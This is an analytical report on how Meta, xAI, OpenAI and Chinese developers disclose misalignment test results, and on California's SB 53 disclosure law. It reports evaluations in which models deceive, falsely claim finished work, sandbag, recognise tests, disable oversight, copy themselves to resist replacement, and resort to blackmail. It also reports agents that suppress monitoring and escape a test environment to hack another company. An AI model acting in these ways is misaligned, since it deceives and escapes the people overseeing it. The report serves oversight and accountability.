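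Meta also used Google's stealth and situational-awareness tests. In the Oversight Pattern test, a model has to work out which emails a monitor checks and leak information through the others. Muse Spark succeeded in 62% of attempts, well above the human baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 35% a year earlier, although the two companies may have set up the test differently. Muse Spark did worse than people on the other three stealth challenges. It passed 4 of the 11 situational-awareness challenges, while each rival model Meta tested passed 6.

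### Apollo's tests of covert behaviour

Apollo tested what Muse Spark would do when nobody told it to be secretive. The model misled people or concealed information in 8% of cases on average. When Apollo gave it impossible coding tasks, it falsely claimed to have completed them in 30% of cases. In 15% of cases, it lied at the request of another AI agent working for it.

In a harsher set of tests, Apollo gave Muse Spark a strong incentive to pursue a goal. The model then learned from company messages that its developers wanted something else and would shut it down and retrain it if it didn't comply. The messages also gave the location of the monitoring system's settings. Meta reported that the model tried to disable oversight "at significant rates". In a similar test, it "often" copied itself to another server and replaced its planned successor.

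Meta gave no figures for either result, so a reader can't tell whether "often" means a third of the runs or nearly all of them. These are probably the two results that bear most directly on whether the model would resist human control. Meta placed the self-copying result under "emerging outcomes", a heading for tests that it considered too unreliable to inform its rating. That caution is reasonable, since the scenarios were simple and made resistance easy.

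### Agentic Misalignment

Meta's worst published misalignment score came from Agentic Misalignment, a benchmark that closely resembles the blackmail scenario in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. In the test, the model works as an assistant that oversees a company's email. It learns that the company plans to replace it, restrict it, or change direction in a way that conflicts with its assigned goal. It can protect itself or its goal only through blackmail, corporate espionage or an action that would kill someone.

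The score is the percentage of 234 such scenarios in which the model recognises that an action is harmful but takes it anyway. Muse Spark scored 47.7. The table compares this and three other results with those of recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Test | Better score | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment), % | Lower | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
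| Honesty under pressure (MASK), % | Higher | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Ordinary and secret tasks both completed undetected, % | Lower | 8.8 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| Medals in machine-learning competitions, % | Lower, for this risk | 15.8 | 18.6 | 52.0 | 40.7 |

Like the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4, the 47.7% rate was measured in a forced-choice test, not in ordinary use. But the test's design can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were given the same choice and never took the harmful action.

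The result also shows that a model's score on MASK, the benchmark of lying under pressure, may reveal little about other kinds of misalignment. Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 have almost the same MASK score, yet one took a harmful action in nearly half of the Agentic Misalignment scenarios and the other in none. A company that relied on MASK alone, as xAI's framework did for its loss-of-control limit, would have seen hardly any difference between them.

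Meta called the rate "substantial" in its summary of the model's behaviour, but left it out of the abstract. In the abstract, Meta praised the model's "low deception rates" and named jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in material the model reads) as areas for improvement. Its launch-day post said the results demonstrated "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". The misuse-emphasis hypothesis predicts this kind of summary, because it holds that a company will discuss its model's weakness against attackers more readily than what the model does by itself. But Meta also printed the 47.7 in a table at the front of the same report, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

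### A model that recognises tests

Apollo found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. The model often called scenarios "alignment tests", sometimes named Apollo as the likely tester, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was being tested. Apollo warned that this made its results on the model's tendencies hard to interpret. For example, the 8% rate of covert behaviour may be lower than the rate in real use.

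Meta followed this up on its own alignment tests by using another AI model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. It then compared Muse Spark's behaviour in those cases with its behaviour in the rest. These signs appeared in 17.6% of cases on public benchmarks but only 1.0% on Meta's unpublished tests. Muse Spark's training data may have included information about the public benchmarks, or the unpublished tests may have seemed more realistic.

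According to Meta, awareness had a statistically significant effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. In all three, the model did better when it suspected a test:

- It correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions 82% of the time, compared with 57% otherwise.
- It invented details about missing images 14% of the time, compared with 32%.
- Its score for following the right instructions when they conflicted was 87%, compared with 82%.

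None of these is a test of deception or sabotage, and Meta concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had not changed the company's overall assessment. On one deception test, the model's output expressed suspicion of being tested in more than a third of cases, but its behaviour was about the same in those cases as in the others.

This evidence is useful but weaker than "3 of 20" suggests. Meta counts 20 evaluations in the abstract, but its detailed analysis refers to 10 and its table lists nine. The table omits Agentic Misalignment, where an effect would matter most. The method also misses cases in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Meta acknowledged this and added that something else, such as a question's difficulty, could explain both the model's suspicion and its behaviour.

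### Why Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower"

Meta's rating depends mainly on what Muse Spark can do. The framework sets "capability checkpoints", such as completing programming tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If a model reaches none of them, Meta rates its risk of loss of control "moderate or lower", whatever its tendencies. If it reaches one, Meta runs harder and more realistic tests and examines the model's tendencies more closely.

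Meta argued that a model is unlikely to escape human control, even if it tries, when it bungles its ordinary task while working on a secret one and a simple monitor usually catches it. xAI could have made the same argument for Grok 4 but didn't. Meta also pointed out that it had released Muse Spark only inside its own chatbot, Meta AI, which couldn't send emails or book appointments. It therefore treated the Agentic Misalignment score as a warning about future products.

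The argument is sound but limited, and parts of it are weaker than the rating implies. One of Meta's example checkpoints is the ability to do much worse on some tests than on others when told to. Muse Spark's scores fell by 32 points on dangerous subjects and by less than half a point on general knowledge, which looks very much like reaching that checkpoint. The harder test requires a model to do this without being detected, and Muse Spark failed it. The rating can still be justified, but it then depends on the monitor catching the model rather than on the model lacking the ability.

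Meta's limits on behaviour are also generous. For example, it would accept a score of up to 50% on Agentic Misalignment. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, but the margin of error runs from about 43% to 52.5%, so it may be over the limit. Meta would require a score of at least 40% on MASK. If it scores MASK as xAI does, a model could lie on 60% of the questions and still pass, which is looser than xAI's own limit. Meta applies these limits only to models that have reached certain checkpoints, and it didn't explain how it chose them.

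The chatbot's restrictions matter less for loss of control than for misuse. Meta wrote in the framework that loss of control may be about as likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company. Muse Spark can't send emails for the public, but that doesn't limit what it can do for Meta's own engineers. Meta promised to assess internal use regularly and to give summaries to the authorities "as appropriate", but it didn't promise to publish them.

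Meta rated the risk from misuse higher. It considered Muse Spark without safeguards "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, and released the model only after adding refusals and monitoring that it judged sufficient. The ratings probably differ because the model outscored human experts in some areas of biology but lagged behind its rivals in autonomous work.

### A shorter report in June

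Meta tested less for its next release. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, covers a version that uses several agents and more computing time to reason about hard problems. This version scored 82.5% for honesty on MASK, down from 89.1%. The scorecard has no figure for Agentic Misalignment.

Meta had a reason for the omission, which might otherwise look like selective disclosure. The new version ran only as a chatbot without tools for users, so Meta skipped tests of autonomous work, including misuse tests such as the hacking challenges it had run in April. The reason isn't entirely convincing for Agentic Misalignment, because Muse Spark had also been only a chatbot when Meta ran that test. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on a later model, includes a section on whether the model acknowledges its earlier misbehaviour, so Meta had not lost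 interest in misalignment.

### Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April and has about seven pages before the references. xAI didn't give a release date in it. It wrote only that the model was already available to the public through its website and mobile apps, so the card can't show how long people had been using Grok 4.20 without one.

The card's "Loss of Control Risk" section is roughly twice as long as its section on malicious use. In it, xAI explained that, to discourage harmful tendencies during training, it used another AI model to look for them and reduced the reward when that model found any.

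The rate of lying on MASK fell to 0.27, from 0.43 for Grok 4. xAI used a modified version of the benchmark. Its figure for Grok 4 is identical to the one it published in August 2025, so it may not have retested the older model. xAI suggested that the improvement might come from better instruction-following, in which case the model may have become more obedient rather than more honest.

The main addition is an automated alignment audit, which xAI built from Petri 2.0, a tool that researchers had published on Anthropic's alignment website. People write short starting scenarios, and the tool expands them into detailed situations that pressure the model to misbehave. xAI reported how often each kind of behaviour appeared.

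| Behaviour in the audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts against the user | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Acts against xAI | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Says that it may be in a test | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Confirms a user's delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Cooperates with misuse in chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Cooperates with misuse when the system prompt encourages it | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

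xAI listed the first two rows under "sabotage", but they don't show a model pursuing goals of its own. The scenarios test whether Grok acts without being asked against someone whose aims are highly unethical. In xAI's example, the model finds evidence that somebody is deliberately flooding a village. People disagree about whether a model should intervene in such a case, and a lower score could mean either that it is easier to control or that it is more willing to go along with an atrocity.

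The last row suggests that greater obedience explains at least part of the change. When the system prompt encouraged cooperation with misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated twice as often as Grok 4, which xAI described as a side effect of better instruction-following. A more obedient model will rebel less, but it will also help more with a malicious business's instructions.

The rates of voiced test awareness are too close to show a trend, especially since xAI gave neither the number of scenarios nor a margin of error. xAI noted that the model might also recognise tests without saying so. In a separate part of the audit, it asked Grok what it would do with no duties or constraints. Grok replied that it would like to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, spread copies of itself and explore the universe. Such an answer is weak evidence of what the model would do, but a company that wanted to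 avoid the subject of misaligned AI would be unlikely to have volunteered it.

xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to audit for deception and scheming. It didn't name them or publish any results. It was equally silent about what outsiders had found when they tested the model for misuse, so the omission isn't specific to misalignment.

xAI was less open about misuse in the card. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the malicious multi-step tasks in AgentHarm, compared with 14% for Grok 4. Attackers hijacked it in 33% of attempts on AgentDojo, compared with 2% for Grok 4. Both increases are large, even allowing for possible differences in set-up, but readers can find them only by looking up the older card. xAI included Grok 4's scores in the table on loss of control, where most results had improved, but left them out of the table on malicious use. It wrote there that its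 safety training could "greatly improve" the model's resistance to attack.

### Why Meta changed

Meta's public reason was that its models were becoming more capable. It wrote that, as they advanced, it was testing how they performed "when given greater autonomy" and whether its controls on them worked. This explanation is plausible, although Meta was preparing for future models more than reacting to Muse Spark, which it considered too weak to pose the risk.

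New staff probably mattered as well. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit that Meta had created the year before and spent billions of dollars to staff and equip (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). In its new framework, Meta made Wang, its chief AI officer, responsible for the whole testing and safeguards process. A preparedness and alignment team in his unit wrote the Muse Spark report. The report's contact person, Summer Yue, had co-written a 2025 article on AI calibration for Scale AI, Wang's previous company. New people therefore did the work, but they may not have persuaded Meta to do it.

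The influence of critics is harder to establish. In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy objected to Meta's exclusive focus on misuse and to the word "uniquely", and Meta later revised the framework on both points. But Meta credited no critic in the change log, and the 14-month gap makes it less likely that it was responding to the objections. California's disclosure law, which covers loss of control, may also have contributed, though Meta mentioned "evolving regulatory requirements" in the framework only as something that might affect future reports.

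Meta could also use tests that barely existed when it wrote its first framework. MASK, Agentic Misalignment, Google's stealth challenges and the test with a secret task all come from papers published in 2025. These tests made the risk much easier to measure a year later, though that doesn't excuse Meta for having left it out.

### Why xAI changed

xAI gave no reason for its wider testing. It didn't claim that Grok 4.20 was more dangerous than its predecessors, writing instead that with safeguards the model posed no significantly greater risk. It named no individual authors, so the card offers no evidence about new staff either.

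The law only partly explains these disclosures. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI cited its December framework, which responds to California's requirements, as the basis for its tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and manipulation, but not for the alignment audit.

Criticism is a better explanation, though the evidence is circumstantial. Stein-Perlman argued in August 2025 that alignment audits were more informative than a benchmark a model passes once before release, and xAI added an audit within eight months. Petri 2.0 may have mattered more, because a company with little published work on misalignment could adapt it instead of building a tool from scratch.

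## July to December 2026: new releases under California's disclosure law

When Meta and xAI published their misalignment results in April 2026, a California law already required some disclosure from them. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Unlike the voluntary commitments, it sets a deadline for safety reports, but it requires very little disclosure about misalignment. xAI's reports that summer contained much less on the subject than its April card.

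### What the law requires

The law applies to any "frontier developer", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The stricter duties and all the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

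A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore drop a numerical limit, as xAI did in June 2026, as long as it explains why.

The developer must also publish a "transparency report" before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, or at the same time. A system card or model card counts if it has the required contents:

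- Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.
- A large developer must also summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its framework, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow the framework.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control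 of its developer or user.

The last of these puts misalignment into the law, which the 2023 commitments and the Seoul text did not name. A framework limited to misuse, like Meta's in 2025, would be hard to defend under this definition. In its findings, the legislature also mentioned "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks, and wrote that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

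Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer or campaign group that notices a missing report can only complain.

### The arguments of 2025 under the new law

SB 53 would have undercut most of the defences that companies gave for their missing reports in 2025. Google, for example, had called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A free public preview would probably not be exempt. The law also does not allow a delay between release and disclosure like the 22 days Google took to publish its first model card or the 42 days xAI took with Grok 4.

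OpenAI would also have to change its argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model," because the law's threshold is based on the computing power used in training. A model above the threshold needs a report even if the same company has a better model, but no report is required for a model below it, however many people use it. Each large developer also explains in its own framework how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, so some fine-tuned versions of the kind that worried Bankston could be released without one.

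It is unclear whether two releases from the spring met the deadline. Meta dated its Muse Spark report 20 days after the launch, and xAI published a card for Grok 4.20 without a release date, one of the items on the list. Neither fact proves a violation, because the law lets a developer publish the information in any document on its website, and Meta had described some of its results on launch day. But nobody can confirm that a report was on time if the company doesn't state when it released the model.

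### How little on misalignment is enough

A large developer could probably satisfy the law with one paragraph on misalignment. It could write that it had used its framework to assess the risk of the model evading control, that it considered the risk low because the model lacked the necessary skills, and that no outside evaluator had taken part. The law requires summaries of the assessments and results, but doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or how many figures it must publish. It encourages developers to match industry best practice but explicitly doesn't require them to.

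The law also requires a framework to describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", but it doesn't require a threshold for deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown. Meta's reasoning about Muse Spark, which relied mainly on what the model couldn't do, would fit this requirement even without the 21 pages of tests that supported it.

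Much of the misalignment that developers have measured falls well short of the law's definition of catastrophe. A coding model that falsely claims to have finished its work, as Muse Spark sometimes did in Apollo's tests, is unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage in one incident. A developer could leave such a result out of its report by arguing that it isn't part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

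Two provisions make it riskier for developers to leave results out. The law bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that had strong evidence of its model evading control and still described the risk as low could be violating this rule. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and those employees would know if the company had withheld a test result.

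### What developers report in confidence

The law requires more information about misalignment in nonpublic reports than in public ones. A framework must cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries.

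Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of incident is clearly about misalignment, because it involves a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so Apollo's results on Muse Spark disabling its oversight wouldn't count.

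These incident reports are confidential too. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of them, with the information anonymised and combined. Readers may learn how many times models deceived their developers but not which models did so, which would not help a business choose between models. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model defeated its monitors could help an attacker or another model do the same.

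### The date of the Grok 4.5 card

Grok 4.5 reportedly launched on 8 July 2026 without a card. xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, dated the card 14 July and issued a revised version on 20 July. If the launch date is right, the card came about six days after the model. That delay is much shorter than Grok 4's, but SB 53 does not allow any delay.

Whether xAI broke the law also depends on how much computing power it used to train Grok 4.5 and whether it had published the required information elsewhere by launch day. The card doesn't state the computing power, but it was probably enough for the law to apply, because xAI describes the model's family as "1.5T-scale" and tests the next model in the family under the framework it wrote to comply with the law. A short page on xAI's website could have been enough to meet the publication requirement.

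The card alone is an incomplete transparency report. It covers the intended uses, restrictions and types of output, but gives no release date apart from the date on the cover, no list of supported languages, and no way to contact the company. Unless xAI published those items separately, its report was incomplete as well as late. xAI had made the model available through its API, the coding tool Cursor and other business products, and planned to add it to its consumer apps later. The model's absence from the consumer apps doesn't excuse a delay, because the law counts release to any third party.

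xAI seems to have published its next card more promptly. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day 9to5Mac reported the model's release. A trade-press claim that Grok 4.6 shipped without a card is therefore probably mistaken, though it could be true of the first few hours, since the date on the cover doesn't show when xAI put the card online. xAI revised the card on 17 August and listed the changes at the front, an improvement on its unannounced deletion from the Grok 4 card a year earlier.

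### What xAI stopped testing for in its cards

In both cards, xAI wrote that the "primary purpose" was to describe the model's capabilities and show where it was most useful. The Grok 4.6 card has 21 sections on how well the model performs at work such as coding, engineering and research. Another 16 cover hacking, biology and chemistry, jailbreaks, harmful requests and self-harm. Only two sections, on pages 37 and 38, cover the model's own tendencies. They report results from a regraded version of MASK and a test of sycophancy.

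Neither of xAI's summer model cards contains the sabotage audit that the company had published in April, or a conclusion about loss of control. The company did state that Grok 4.6 scored below the safety thresholds in xAI's framework for dangerous knowledge about weapons, but it didn't give the thresholds.

The table compares some results from the two cards. Lower figures are better, except for the shares of truthful work reports and refusals.

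| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (regraded MASK) | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Sycophancy | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Political bias | 20.4% | Not reported |
| Reports on its own work that were fully true | 84.0% | Not reported |
| Standard jailbreaks that succeeded | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded in a public test (StrongREJECT) | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Harmful or dual-use hacking requests answered | 7.8% | 6.9% |
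| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9% | 100.0% |

The most important omission from the August card is the test in the fourth row, which SpaceXAI calls FalseClaimBench. An agent works on software and then reports what it did, and the testers check the report against the files to see whether the agent claimed edits, fixes or commands that it never carried out. The test measures the kind of dishonesty that matters most in a coding model, which MASK doesn't cover. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, against 59% for Claude Opus 4.8, but about one in six still contained something false. xAI had listed the test with the coding benchmarks rather than the other behaviour tests, and it left the test out of the Grok 4.6 card.

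This is better evidence of selective disclosure than anything in xAI's earlier record. The company had published sabotage results for one model and omitted them for the next two, but kept reporting on misuse in detail. Its misuse reporting had improved since April, because it now printed Grok 4.5's scores beside Grok 4.6's, including the two that declined, on StrongREJECT and self-harm.

The evidence about xAI's motive is weaker. xAI gave no reason for dropping the audit, and most of the April results had improved, so it had no obvious bad trend to hide. The new cards seem to be written for businesses deciding whether to buy the model, which could explain why they contain less about sabotage, but not why they still include 11 sections on hacking, biology and chemistry. xAI may have kept those tests because its framework sets thresholds for dangerous knowledge, whereas in June it had dropped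 its only limit for lying. The Grok 4.5 card described the MASK result as an indicator to track rather than a pass-or-fail test.

### Capabilities that make the missing tests matter more

xAI's argument that hacking tests also reveal part of the risk of losing control is less reassuring for Grok 4.6 than it was for Grok 4. In a test that asks a model to reproduce known software flaws, xAI reported a score of 79.7% without safeguards, close to the 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI wrote that the improvements over Grok 4.5 were mostly in defence and not in carrying out complete attacks, and that outside evaluators had confirmed its cyber results. It didn't name the evaluators or mention any outside test of deception.

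xAI also reported that an early version of Grok 4.6 had spent five hours trying to make its own chat service run faster. The model tried 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes, three of which xAI now uses. They sped up two stages of the service by 1.5% and 3.1%. These are small gains, but xAI described research of this kind as a way to strengthen "the model-training loop" and expected it to contribute significantly to progress elsewhere.

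Meta had tested the same ability in Muse Spark as a loss-of-control risk. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI put its results under "R&D enablement" and didn't discuss any risk from them, so readers have to recognise for themselves that the results are relevant to loss of control.

### Why 1.90% is not an improvement on 43%

Grok 4 lied on 43% of the MASK questions in August 2025. A year later, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but it used a new version of the test, MASK-Rectified, with different grading rules. Under these rules, a false answer doesn't count as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role rather than stating a genuine belief.

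The original benchmark creates much of its pressure to lie by assigning the model a role. In the zoo example, a false answer to the tourist about mammoths counts as a lie under the original rule but may be acceptable under the new one, because the model was playing a marketing assistant. An unknown share of Grok 4's 430 lies in 1,000 questions could therefore stop counting as lies without any change in the model.

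xAI has a point, since a model that plays a villain in a story isn't deceiving anyone. But the tourist in the example doesn't know that the assistant is playing a role, and businesses routinely give a model a role when they put it in front of customers. If the new rule excuses those answers, it excludes some of the lies that matter most to the public. xAI described the rule in a single footnote and published no examples, so readers can't tell where it draws the line.

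A fair comparison would need both models graded by the same rule, but xAI published neither a score for Grok 4 under the new rule nor a score for Grok 4.6 under the original one. The questions may also differ, because xAI describes the set only as "derived from MASK". For the same reasons, the old 50% limit can't be applied to the new figure.

Grok 4.5, the only model in the two cards with a comparable score, had a lying rate of 0.67%. The rate thus nearly tripled in a month, from a very low level. xAI gave no sample size, so some of the increase may be chance. xAI also corrected the MASK result in the 17 August revision without listing the earlier figure.

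SpaceXAI reported a sycophancy rate of 0.01% for Grok 4.5, or one answer in 10,000. Grok 4.1 had scored between 0.19 and 0.23, which is 19% to 23%. Training may have nearly eliminated the problem, or the company may have made the test easier. Someone may also have added a percentage sign to a fraction, in which case the true rates would be 1% for Grok 4.5 and 4% for Grok 4.6.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

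The first public accusation under SB 53 was against OpenAI. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

The complaint shows how the law changes the status of a safety framework. In 2025, a company that ignored its framework had broken a promise. Since January 2026, a large developer that does so has also broken the law, even if it published every document on time. This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to promise less in them. A developer can be fined for exceeding a numerical limit it set, but violations are much harder to show when a framework describes the developer's approach in general terms.

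Fortune wrote that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the attorney general would have to prove several violations to reach that amount.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI later in the year, but over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

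Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. His office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Another of the department's investigations, opened in January, concerns the misuse of Grok to make sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

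The suit followed on 16 November. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies go well beyond SB 53's capped fines, which may be why he relied on older, broader laws.

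Disclosure is still part of the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that nobody knows the full extent of its violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". He also alleges that the company developed models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. No court has tested these allegations yet, and some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press, he cited the company's disclosure in early October that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report from about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

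The October disclosure describes behaviour close to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Whether it met the definition depends on whether the agents used deception and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI reported the behaviour to the state, that report is confidential. The public learned about the behaviour because OpenAI chose to publish it.

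The suit supports the part of the misuse-emphasis hypothesis about incentives, because the state blamed the developer for what its models did. Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He then used the company's admissions against it, which other developers' lawyers have probably noticed.

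But OpenAI's response doesn't fit the prediction that a developer in this position will talk about misuse. When Adam Raine's parents sued, the company pointed to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. This time it spoke of "misaligned model activity" and told CBS News that the suit singled it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". It could hardly have blamed misuse, since no outsider had misused the models. Still, a company can also spread the blame by presenting misalignment as an unsolved scientific problem that all developers share.

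## Open-weight developers and the company scorecards

Nearly all the companies whose safety reports critics have argued over are American. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China and Mistral in France seldom come up, although they are best known for open-weight models, which developers can't recall after release. The three Chinese companies' newest models are about equally capable. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, of 157.4 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 155.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 155.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. Capability therefore can't explain much of any difference in what the three companies disclose.

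None of the three joined the 2023 White House commitments or was an original signatory in Seoul, so publishing nothing would not break a promise of that kind. Mistral did sign in Seoul and promised to publish a safety framework, but it still had none in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### DeepSeek's report on V4

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is more than 50 pages long. Its table of contents lists sections on architecture, training, benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none on safety. The opening summary of results covers knowledge, reasoning, agent tasks and long documents, but not misuse or misalignment. A passing mention of either later in the report would still be little disclosure.

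DeepSeek was open about other aspects of the model. It disclosed that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time, and that it trained on 33 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Several American companies disclose less about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic model information. DeepSeek's report is also so detailed that haste is a poor explanation for what it leaves out. DeepSeek seems to treat a technical report as a description of engineering, in which safety has no obvious place.

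In 2025 the company published safety material with its journal article on R1, an earlier model. The V4 report has no safety section, which looks like a step back, although a journal may expect safety material that a company wouldn't have to include in its own report.

California's disclosure law probably wouldn't have required DeepSeek to disclose more. By the common rule of thumb of six computing operations per active parameter per token, the initial training of V4 Pro took about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the law's threshold. Unless later training took about nine times as many operations as that, V4 Pro is not a frontier model under the law, however well it performs.

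### What the American government tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, supplied some of the missing information. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

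A presidential plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". These are reasons to suspect some bias in the choice of tests, but such bias would hardly explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

CAISI tested V4 Pro the following spring but reported only on its capabilities and cost (CAISI, 2026). V4 Pro solved about 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. Without new results on jailbreaks or hijacking, CAISI's two evaluations don't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards had improved.

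The second evaluation did show how much a developer's choice of tests can affect how capable a model appears. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on a set CAISI had fixed in advance. A developer's choice of tests could likewise make a model look safer than it is.

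### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 through its website, apps and API. The company promised in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the weights by 27 July, and left further details of its evaluations to a technical report. People could therefore use the model before they could read those details.

Moonshot has since released the weights and the report. A third party's *Kimi K3* research notes, which cover the release, list a "cyber-capability evaluation" among the results. If Moonshot ran that evaluation itself, its disclosure covers at least one kind of misuse, but the phrase could equally refer to a test by the British and American governments.

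The UK and US governments jointly tested Kimi K3 and described the work in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice in 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20.

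The comparison understates the practical risk from Kimi K3. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Despite its own safeguards, Kimi K3 helped with attacks "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An attacker might get more useful help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

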